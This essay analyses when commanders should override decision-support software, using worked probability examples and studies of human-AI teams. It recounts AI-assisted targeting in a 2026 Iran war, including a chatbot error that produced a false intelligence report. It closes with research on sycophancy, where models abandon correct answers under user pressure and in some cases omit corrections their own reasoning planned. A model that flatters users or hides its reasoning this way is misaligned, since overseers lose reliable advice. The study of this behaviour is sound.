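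## The commander who overrides every machine: a worked calculation

The colonel has ignored her software for four months. Whether she is wrong to do so depends mostly on how often she and the software are each right, and on whether they make the same mistakes. Nobody in her brigade has measured this, so the numbers below are invented for illustration, except those attributed to a named study.

### Ignoring the machine, following it and contradicting it

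Suppose the colonel has to judge 100 vehicles, 50 hostile and 50 harmless. She is right about 70 and the machine is right about 80, and each is as accurate on hostile vehicles as on harmless ones. Their errors are independent, so the machine is no more likely to be wrong about the vehicles she misjudges than about the others.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel right | 56 | 14 |
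| Colonel wrong | 24 | 6 |

The colonel gets 70 of 100 cases right if she ignores the machine and 80 if she follows it. An officer who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would get 20 right. Under blanket override, the colonel ignores the machine but still reaches the same answer in 62 cases, and both are right in 56 of those.

Whether the colonel follows or ignores the machine changes the result only in the 38 cases where they disagree. The machine is right in 24 of these and the colonel in 14, which accounts for the ten-point gap. If she could pick the right answer in every disagreement, she would reach 94.

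For yes-or-no questions where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the machine beats following it only if more than half of the overrides are right. The colonel's overrides are right 14 times out of 38, or 37 percent. Random overrides would be right 20 percent of the time, so she has some skill, but not enough. She could remember 14 times when she was right and the machine was wrong, even though she would have done better by always following it.

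### Overriding only when she is sure

Now suppose the colonel is sure of herself in half the cases and right in 90 percent of those. In the other half she is guessing, and is right 50 percent of the time. Her total is still 70. If she trusts herself when she is sure and the machine when she is not, she gets 45 right in the first half and 40 in the second, for a total of 85, which is better than either of them alone.

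| | Disagreements | Colonel right | Machine right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel sure | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Colonel guessing | 25 | 5 | 20 |

If the colonel overrides selectively, she keeps the 13 overrides that mostly help and drops the 25 that mostly hurt. She can improve on the machine even if it is better overall, but she needs to recognise the cases in which she is better.

The result depends heavily on her calibration, because the rule beats following the machine only if her sure judgments are right more than 80 percent of the time. If they are right only 57 percent of the time, as Friedman found for statements that security officials gave a 90 percent chance, the rule gives 28.5 + 40 = 68.5, well below the machine's 80. This colonel is also a worse judge overall, since she gets only 53.5 right by herself. But a colonel who is right 70 percent of the time whether she feels sure or not would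 still get only 75 from the rule.

### When a wrongful strike is worse than a missed one

So far every mistake has counted equally. Suppose instead that striking a harmless vehicle is nine times as bad as failing to strike a hostile one. By the rule applied earlier to Flight 655, the colonel should strike only if the chance that the vehicle is hostile exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent.

Half the vehicles are hostile, so the odds start even. When the machine classifies a vehicle as hostile, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The colonel should hold fire, even though the machine is probably right. If she has independently reached the same conclusion, the odds are

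4/1 × 7/3 = 28/3,

or 90.3 percent, which is just enough to strike.

The table gives the total penalty for several policies over the 100 vehicles, with 1 point for each hostile vehicle missed and 9 points for each harmless one struck.

| The colonel strikes | Hostile struck | Harmless struck | Hostile missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever she thinks the vehicle is hostile | 35 | 15 | 15 | 150 |
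| Whenever the machine does | 40 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Only when she is sure | 22.5 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 50 |
| Only when both think so | 28 | 3 | 22 | 49 |
| Only when she is sure and the machine agrees | 18 | 0.5 | 32 | 36.5 |

Following the machine was the better policy when all mistakes counted equally, but it now leads to twice the loss of never striking. Rejecting its recommendation to strike is often sound here, even if the colonel doesn't believe the machine is wrong. But she still needs the machine, because on her own she does no better than never striking, even if she strikes only when she is sure. The loss is lowest when she strikes only if the machine agrees with her own decision to strike.

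Her calibration also matters. If her sure judgments were right only 57 percent of the time, striking when she was sure and the machine agreed would result in a loss of about 58, more than the loss from never striking.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) state the general principle in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a second opinion has value for a decision only if it could change whether the decision-maker acts. They tested this with an AI model that reads chest X-rays and five radiologists, each looking for five conditions. When both kinds of error were equally bad, all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition included cases where the radiologist's opinion would have changed the decision. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed condition, only seven did. The radiologists knew just as much, but their opinions rarely raised the probability of a condition enough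 to justify treatment.

### When she and the machine make the same mistakes

The 90.3 percent figure depends on independent errors. A colonel and her software often read the same drone report, and the same camouflage can fool them both. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula for how often both are wrong. If the colonel's error rate is *h*, the machine's is *m*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then

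chance that both are wrong = *hm* + *r* × √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *m*(1 − *m*)).

With error rates of 30 and 20 percent, a correlation of only about 0.014 between their errors brings their accuracy when they agree below the 90 percent needed to strike. At a correlation of 0.3, that accuracy is only 84 percent. Striking whenever both classify a vehicle as hostile would then produce a loss of 71 instead of 49, so the colonel would do better never to strike.

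A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some tasks. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four AI models spotted fake images presented as legal evidence. The correlation between whether people were right and whether each model was right ranged from 0.26 to 0.34. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction when forecasting the results of social science experiments.

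Correlation leaves the totals at 70 for ignoring the machine and 80 for following it, but it makes the colonel's overrides slightly less accurate. At a correlation of 0.3, she and the machine disagree only 27 times, and she is right in about 31 percent of those cases instead of 37 percent.

A second machine would help less than a second person. The four models in the legal evidence study correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models from different companies. If two machines are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors correlate at 0.75, then when they agree, they are right about 83 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent if their errors were independent. A headquarters that buys three similar systems and waits for all of them to agree may therefore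 learn little more than it would from one.

People also tend to overlook the evidence they share with an adviser. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a decision-maker who shares some evidence with an adviser but treats the advice as independent confirmation. If the colonel and the software both rely entirely on one report that is right 70 percent of the time, their agreement is also right 70 percent of the time. If she thinks the figure is 90.3 percent, she will strike when she should not. In this theory, accurate advice can make decisions worse, and hiding it from the decision-maker is sometimes the best policy. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never be worse off for seeing the advice.

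### How people do when they can overrule a machine

The colonel in the calculation follows a simple rule perfectly, but real people have to work out for themselves when to trust a machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's output.

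Effects in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | Effect |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when the person was better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 |

People with a machine's advice did better than people without it, which counts against blanket override. But when the machine was more accurate than the people, as it is in the colonel's case, people who could overrule it usually did worse than the machine alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When the same set-up was used for identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues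 suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the machine is wrong.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before most people had used a capable language model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is estimated from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The agents may have made errors that the researchers' small checks missed, but the earlier analysis found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies.

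There are exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with a language model's advice did about 10 percent better than the stronger of the two working alone. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a formula that combined one doctor's diagnosis with one language model's was more accurate than either. No one in that study had the final say or could reject good advice. When a model missed the correct diagnosis completely, individual doctors still listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time.

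How people respond to disagreement helps explain the usual shortfall. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, in which the AI was right 77 percent of the time. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. If the colonel behaved like this, she would get

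56 + (24 × 0.34) + (14 × 0.80) ≈ 75

right, better than ignoring the machine but worse than following it.

Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the machine judge separately, and that a second person who has seen neither answer decides when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this did better than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. If the colonel's tiebreaker were an operations officer as accurate as she is, with independent errors, the total would rise to 82.6. But the real tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 percent of the time, because people and machines tended to find the same cases difficult. At their rates, the total would be about 79.6, almost the same as following the machine. The colonel would also need a second officer for 38 decisions in 100, which is too many in a fast battle but may be reasonable for decisions that take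 hours.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges provide better evidence about experienced officials than most laboratory experiments do. In one American city, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime before trial, and recommends release or detention, but the judge may override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates what would have happened if the city had followed the algorithm while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did.

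The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved. A commander's record likewise doesn't show what would have happened under the plans she rejected.

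Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better when they overrode the algorithm than if they had overridden it at random. Overall, 90 percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Both groups overrode it about equally often and had similar experience, so a general would learn little about the quality of the colonel's overrides by counting them.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been released and then arrested for a serious violent crime. A colonel who has just lost a platoon to an ambush could easily make the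 same mistake, and would feel she had a specific reason for it.

### When ignoring every recommendation is justified

Always overriding the machine is reasonable if its advice is uninformative. On a yes-or-no question with even odds, a machine that is right half the time adds nothing, and reading its output wastes time. Reliably wrong advice is useful because the colonel could do the opposite.

Overriding every recommendation is also reasonable if an enemy may be manipulating the advice and she cannot tell when. A competent enemy would leave most of the machine's recommendations alone, so that its record stayed good, and corrupt the few that mattered most to him. An 80 percent record would then be no guide to the next important decision. Even so, she should ignore the machine only until someone has checked its data, and she should check whether her own reports come from the same source as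 that data.

The remaining case is fully redundant advice, where the software knows nothing that she does not already know and analyses it no better. She loses nothing by ignoring such advice, and avoids counting the same evidence twice. She also loses nothing by ignoring informative advice when the stakes are so lopsided that no recommendation could change her decision. If a wrongful strike were 50 times as bad as a missed one, she would need to be 98 percent sure to strike. Even when she is at her surest and the machine agrees, she can be only 97.3 percent sure.

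The colonel has not shown that any of this applies to her. She trusts her own reading of the ground and the enemy, which may be a good reason to override the software on some questions but is not evidence of its accuracy on others. She could find out by writing down her own answer before she sees the software's and comparing both with what happened. If the machine is right in 63 percent of disagreements, as in the example, she would need about 110 disagreements to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing its record from a coin toss at the usual standard of statistical significance. Collecting that many would take roughly 290 decisions with known outcomes. Until then, exercises and test results are a better guide than her memory of four months. The calculation also leaves out whether she expects more blame for a failed override than for following bad advice, which may affect her choice.

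### What blanket override does to a staff

The calculation also holds the machine's accuracy fixed. In practice it depends on people who enter reports, correct errors and tell the technicians when something looks wrong. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why a superior who can overrule everyone may get less work from them. Suppose a subordinate gains a benefit *b* when his proposal prevails, and the superior decides on her own information with probability *E*. Each extra unit of probability that he finds a good proposal is then worth

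(1 − *E*) × *b*

to him. Under blanket override *E* is 1, so the effort gains him nothing. A conscientious officer may still do the work out of duty, but he will probably do more of it for a commander who sometimes uses the result. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior can preserve some of this motivation by earning a reputation for intervening only in important matters, which is easier under selective override.

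Staff can fall silent without being afraid. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes silence out of fear from silence out of resignation, in which people want to speak but do not expect that to change anything. Stalin's intelligence officers had reason to be afraid, while the colonel's staff are more likely to become resigned. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists routinely failing to act on suggestions among the management practices that make employees stop offering them.

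Over time, the colonel's policy could therefore create its own justification. If her staff stop maintaining the data and the machine's accuracy falls from 80 percent to 60, she will be right to trust her own judgment, at 70 percent, over the machine's, and anyone who checks the record will agree with her. But her accuracy also depends on what her officers tell her about ammunition, roads and the enemy. If they put less effort into that too, her accuracy will fall, and she will no longer have a good machine to compare her judgment with.

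## The Iran war of 2026: AI-assisted targeting and a false intelligence report

The colonel ignores her software, but American commanders in the Iran war of 2026 used similar software to support almost every strike. The war began on 28 February with a joint American and Israeli attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and was still going on in late November.

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school that an American database still listed as a military site. An analyst had reportedly flagged changes at the site years earlier, but the commanders never heard about it. That spring, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot's mistake had reached their commanders in what looked like an ordinary intelligence report.

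### How Maven turns data into targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes five people who watched one screen all day and still missed a lot. The project's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and aim a weapon at it. Google did not renew its contract with the project, so Cukor took the idea to Palantir, a data analysis company, and it became the Maven Smart System.

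Maven collects about 179 streams of data, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and shows them on one map. Image-recognition software picks out objects such as vehicles. Information about fixed sites, such as what a building is for, comes from military databases that analysts maintain largely by hand. Language models then speed up the work between finding a possible target and deciding what to do about it, and a commander decides whether to strike.

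Press accounts differ about how much the language models did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, the model made by Anthropic, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson says language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in images. Her account is more reliable because she investigated Maven for a book, while The Decoder was summarising other outlets. Giorgos Verdi, a policy researcher quoted by Desmarais in *AI on the battlefield*, also thought Claude had done "more mundane tasks", such as analysing satellite images.

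Maven's accuracy depends on where the military uses it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its image recognition worked poorly on tanks and snow, and engineers had to retrain it overnight with pictures of Russian columns. A commander therefore cannot assume software that worked well in one war will work well in the next.

### The pace of strikes

The first two figures below come from Manson and cover US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The third comes from *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) and may include Israeli strikes.

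| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 10 days | 6,000 | 600 |
| First month | 13,000 | about 430 |

The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the American total at 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

On the first day American forces hit a target every 86 seconds on average, but people could have had longer than that to check each one, because planners choose many targets before a war starts and different teams can check them at the same time. If each target needed an hour of one person's time, 100 people could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators had to review targets was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure. Time was probably shortest for moving targets, which planners could not have studied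 in advance.

A high number of strikes also makes rare errors more likely to kill someone. Suppose that one target record in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. The chance that a list of 1,000 targets contains at least one such error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

A check that caught nine errors in ten would reduce this to about 10 percent. The error rate is hypothetical, but a military that strikes ten times as many targets needs records with a tenth of the error rate to keep the number of mistakes the same.

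### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), American officials said the air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. A target hit so early in the war was probably on a list that planners had prepared beforehand.

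Estimates of the death toll differ slightly, and nobody has produced a final count. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children.

The UN mission, a panel of independent experts, published the most detailed findings in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had attacked the school with Tomahawk cruise missiles. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. After the first hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, where the second killed many of them.

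The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not gone astray or been aimed at the base next door. The Americans may not have known it was a school. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that the United States had failed to update its targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. It judged this reckless, and called the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court would require, and its finding is not legally binding.

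The White House and the State Department dismissed the report and criticized the Human Rights Council, the UN body that had set up the mission. President Donald Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked a girls' school on purpose. His statement is compatible with the mission's finding, because a person can recklessly attack a school without knowing it is a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. By late November the Pentagon had not published the results of its own investigation.

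### The outdated record and the analyst's note

Most information about the error comes from press reports based on unpublished findings and unnamed officials. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the military had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in an intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The military later reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

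The Decoder's headline says the note identified the building as a school, but the article says only that the analyst flagged changes at a site that had by then become a school. A reviewer could more easily overlook a note about new walls or gates than one that mentioned children. But even a vague note would have been a reason to get newer imagery. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

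The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The military plans to replace it with an automated system, but that project is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office warned in 2020 about long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. At Minab, a correct warning seems to have disappeared without anyone deciding to suppress it, unlike in the Israeli case of 1973, when Gedalia withheld Siman-Tov's documents.

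American commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that targeting was a dying career field and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

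### What is known about AI's role

Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, relays this report but mentions only AI in its headline. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave each cause until the Pentagon publishes the review.

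AI almost certainly did not create the error. The record was wrong years before the war, and people had reviewed the building and left the record unchanged. A planner with a paper map and the same database could have chosen the same target.

But AI may have removed a chance to catch the error. Erfan says the military relied on the software for work that had once taken human analysts hours. An analyst who spent an hour on the building might have looked for a recent photograph and seen a playground. Analysts may also have made an error of omission if the software raised no alarm. Still, the earlier reviewers missed the error too, so more human work might not have helped.

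The colonel would still have attacked the school if she had overridden Maven but picked the building from the same database. To catch the mistake, she needed a source that did not depend on that database, such as a new picture or someone who knew the town.

Little evidence exists on whether Maven increases or reduces civilian deaths overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, studied early use of the system in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and it found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. Other things may have changed at the same time, so this does not show that AI caused the increase, but it is a reason not to assume that AI makes strikes safer.

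### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets.

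These changes address the kind of error reported at Minab. Suppose one of 1,000 targets is really a school, and the software flags it along with 5 percent of the legitimate targets. Analysts would then have about 51 targets to examine closely instead of 1,000. But they might stop checking the other 949, some of which could be wrong in ways the software does not detect.

Maven still cannot correct the official database. If Maven flags a building and the commander removes it from that day's list, somebody must also fix its entry in the database, or the same building could appear in the next plan. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results of strikes. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticizes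 the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a disaster like Minab.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated across the military, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode. The Pentagon did not comment, and Central Command had no immediate response, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

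The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando units. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's account, the analyst put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

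Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that military aircraft were already in the air and that, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then reexamined the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

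One source said the episode "almost started a war", though China might have responded to a boarding with protests or sanctions instead. Even then, the United States would have used force against a rival nuclear power's ship for a false reason, and this would have been clear as soon as anyone opened the cargo.

### Which checks failed and which one worked

| Stage | Possible check | What happened |
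|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest and the intercepts | The analyst did not detect the error |
| AI formats the report | The report says that a chatbot identified the cargo | Officials seem to have learned this only later |
| The report circulates | A second analyst checks the evidence | No such check is reported |
| Forces prepare to board | Officials examine the underlying intelligence | They found the error and stopped the operation |

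The check that worked came last, when it was hardest to do and time was shortest. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Commanders normally assume that a trained person has weighed the sources in a standard report, but here AI produced both the conclusion and the format that made people trust it.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The term fits the commanders less well, because they seem not to have known they were relying on a machine. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier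 to be confident while knowing less about the sources.

A label on the report saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had confirmed it would probably have helped. Someone might then have examined the manifest before any aircraft took off. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the commanders had only minutes to decide, as Rogers did aboard the *Vincennes*. A cargo ship is slow, and officers could have watched it for a few more hours.

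CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. This error came to light because someone was about to act on it. A false report that only makes a commander slightly more suspicious of a ship or a village might never get the same scrutiny.

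### Dismissals and warnings at the top

While the military was adopting these tools, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were replacing many of the people who advise on the use of force. The table lists only prominent cases.

| Date | Person or post | Public reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Hegseth said the president deserved to choose his own advisers |
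| February 2025 | Admiral Lisa Franchetti, head of the navy, and General James Slife, the air force's second-ranking officer | No specific reason |
| February 2025 | The top lawyers of the army, navy and air force | Hegseth said he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders |
| April 2025 | General Timothy Haugh, head of the National Security Agency | None |
| May 2025 | Michael Collins, acting head of the National Intelligence Council | The intelligence director's office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence |
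| August 2025 | Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Officials cited a loss of confidence |
| April 2026 | General Randy George, head of the army | None |

Two of the intelligence officials had led organisations whose assessments contradicted Trump. Collins's council had rejected Trump's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang. The DIA had estimated that American strikes in June 2025 had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months, while Trump said they had obliterated it. The administration did not cite either assessment as the reason for a dismissal. But other officials could see that the dismissals followed the assessments, much as Soviet officers could see that Proskurov had argued with Stalin and then lost his post.

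A president is entitled to choose his advisers, and a commander who has lost confidence in an adviser gains little by keeping him. Hegseth's reason for replacing the lawyers is more worrying, because a military lawyer sometimes has to say that an order would be illegal. If the new lawyers believe they will lose their jobs for saying so, the president will have less protection against giving an illegal order by mistake.

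Some advisers still gave warnings. Shortly before the war, American news organisations reported that Brown's successor, General Dan Caine, had told Trump that a campaign against Iran would carry serious risks, partly because munitions were in short supply. Trump denied that Caine opposed a war and said Caine thought the United States would win easily. In March 2026 Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Trump replied that Iran was a threat and that Kent was weak on security.

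In July Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that his forces had "mostly exhausted" the list of targets in Iran. This was useful advice, because software that finds and processes targets quickly cannot determine whether hitting more of them will end a war. Feldstein thinks American leaders mistook the speed and number of strikes for progress towards victory. The war was still going on four months after Cooper's warning.

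No published evidence shows that any of these dismissals caused the Minab strike or the false ship report. The DIA is responsible for the outdated target database, but the analyst's note and the audit office's warning both came years before Kruse lost his job. A new military lawyer would have seen the same wrong record as the old one. The reported staffing cuts are more closely connected to Minab, since officials in the Pentagon's review named them as a cause. Erfan says the cuts affected the office that worked on protecting civilians. If the review is ever published, it should show whether anyone in that office would have examined the school before the strike.

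## Language models as military advisers

Some officers who saw a disaster coming objected and then dropped the objection, as Markham did off Tripoli in 1893. A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might keep objecting in such cases. The Council on Foreign Relations article *DoD's AI Balancing Act* describes an emerging use of these models to help senior American officials develop courses of action and test them against an imagined enemy. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London says models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists".

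### The case for a machine dissenter

A language model doesn't risk its career or its life by disagreeing with a commander. An officer can ask it to criticise a plan and get a list of objections within seconds. It answers officers of any rank, so a junior officer can test a doubt before raising it with a superior. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, are sceptical of war games played only by models, but they think models could help human players work out how an adversary might respond.

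Tryon's officers had already told him that the ships did not have room to turn. A language model on the *Victoria* could have confirmed this, which might have reassured an officer who doubted his own arithmetic. But the fleet needed someone who would keep objecting after Tryon repeated the order, so a model would have helped only if it kept giving the same answer when a confident admiral disagreed.

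A model told to attack every plan has the same weakness as an official human dissenter who objects to nearly everything. It objects whether the plan is good or bad, so only its arguments can help the commander.

### How training on approval encourages agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. One cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage of training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them rather than because it is true, the language model learns to agree.

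Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, attribute chatbots' agreeableness partly to this training. They also cite research by Rathje and colleagues, who found that people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that removes sycophancy may therefore make its product less popular.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found that models shifted their analytical estimates towards the conclusion a user seemed to want, and that more capable models did this more. The paper suggests that more capable models are better at picking up hints about what the user hopes to hear. Similar hints occur in intelligence work. A colonel who asks how soon her brigade can take a bridge shows which answer she would like without stating an opinion.

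### How often models give in

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long models keep to a correct answer under pressure. They used 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A second language model played a user who was sure of the assumption, never conceded, and made a new argument each turn. They counted a failure only when the model stated the false claim as its own view or had not given the correct answer in the first place.

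| Model | No correct answer at first | Failed within 5 turns | Failed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |

Few commanders would argue with software for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are a better guide to a single conversation. A staff that returns to the same question all night could come closer to the conditions of the 25-turn test.

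Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the failures that Tang and colleagues analysed, depending on the model. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the answer omitted it, so an officer who read only the answer would not have known about the planned correction.

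A simple instruction to put accuracy first may help keep a model from giving in to a commander. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in everyday conversations with five messages from a simulated user. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in. They may do so less often in ordinary use, because the researchers favoured scenarios on which another model had failed. When told to put accuracy first, the models held to the facts but became cold towards the user, which a commander could probably tolerate. The test also penalises a model that does not change its answer when the user offers good evidence, so a model cannot pass just by never changing its answer. Whoever sets up the software would have to make sure that the commander could not remove the instruction.

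A model that treats all ranks alike, as promised, may give in to all of them. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models and found that a bare assertion of a wrong answer produced more sycophancy than an appeal to authority. If the same is true of military rank, a lieutenant could talk a model out of a correct answer about as easily as a general could.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers when asked the neutral question "Are you sure?" When users made a false counter-claim, models reversed 13 to 27.5 percent of the judgments that had been correct. The successful war leaders Eliot Cohen describes questioned their generals to find out which plans rested on weak reasoning. If a commander questions a model in the same way and its answer changes, the commander cannot assume that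 the first answer was weak.

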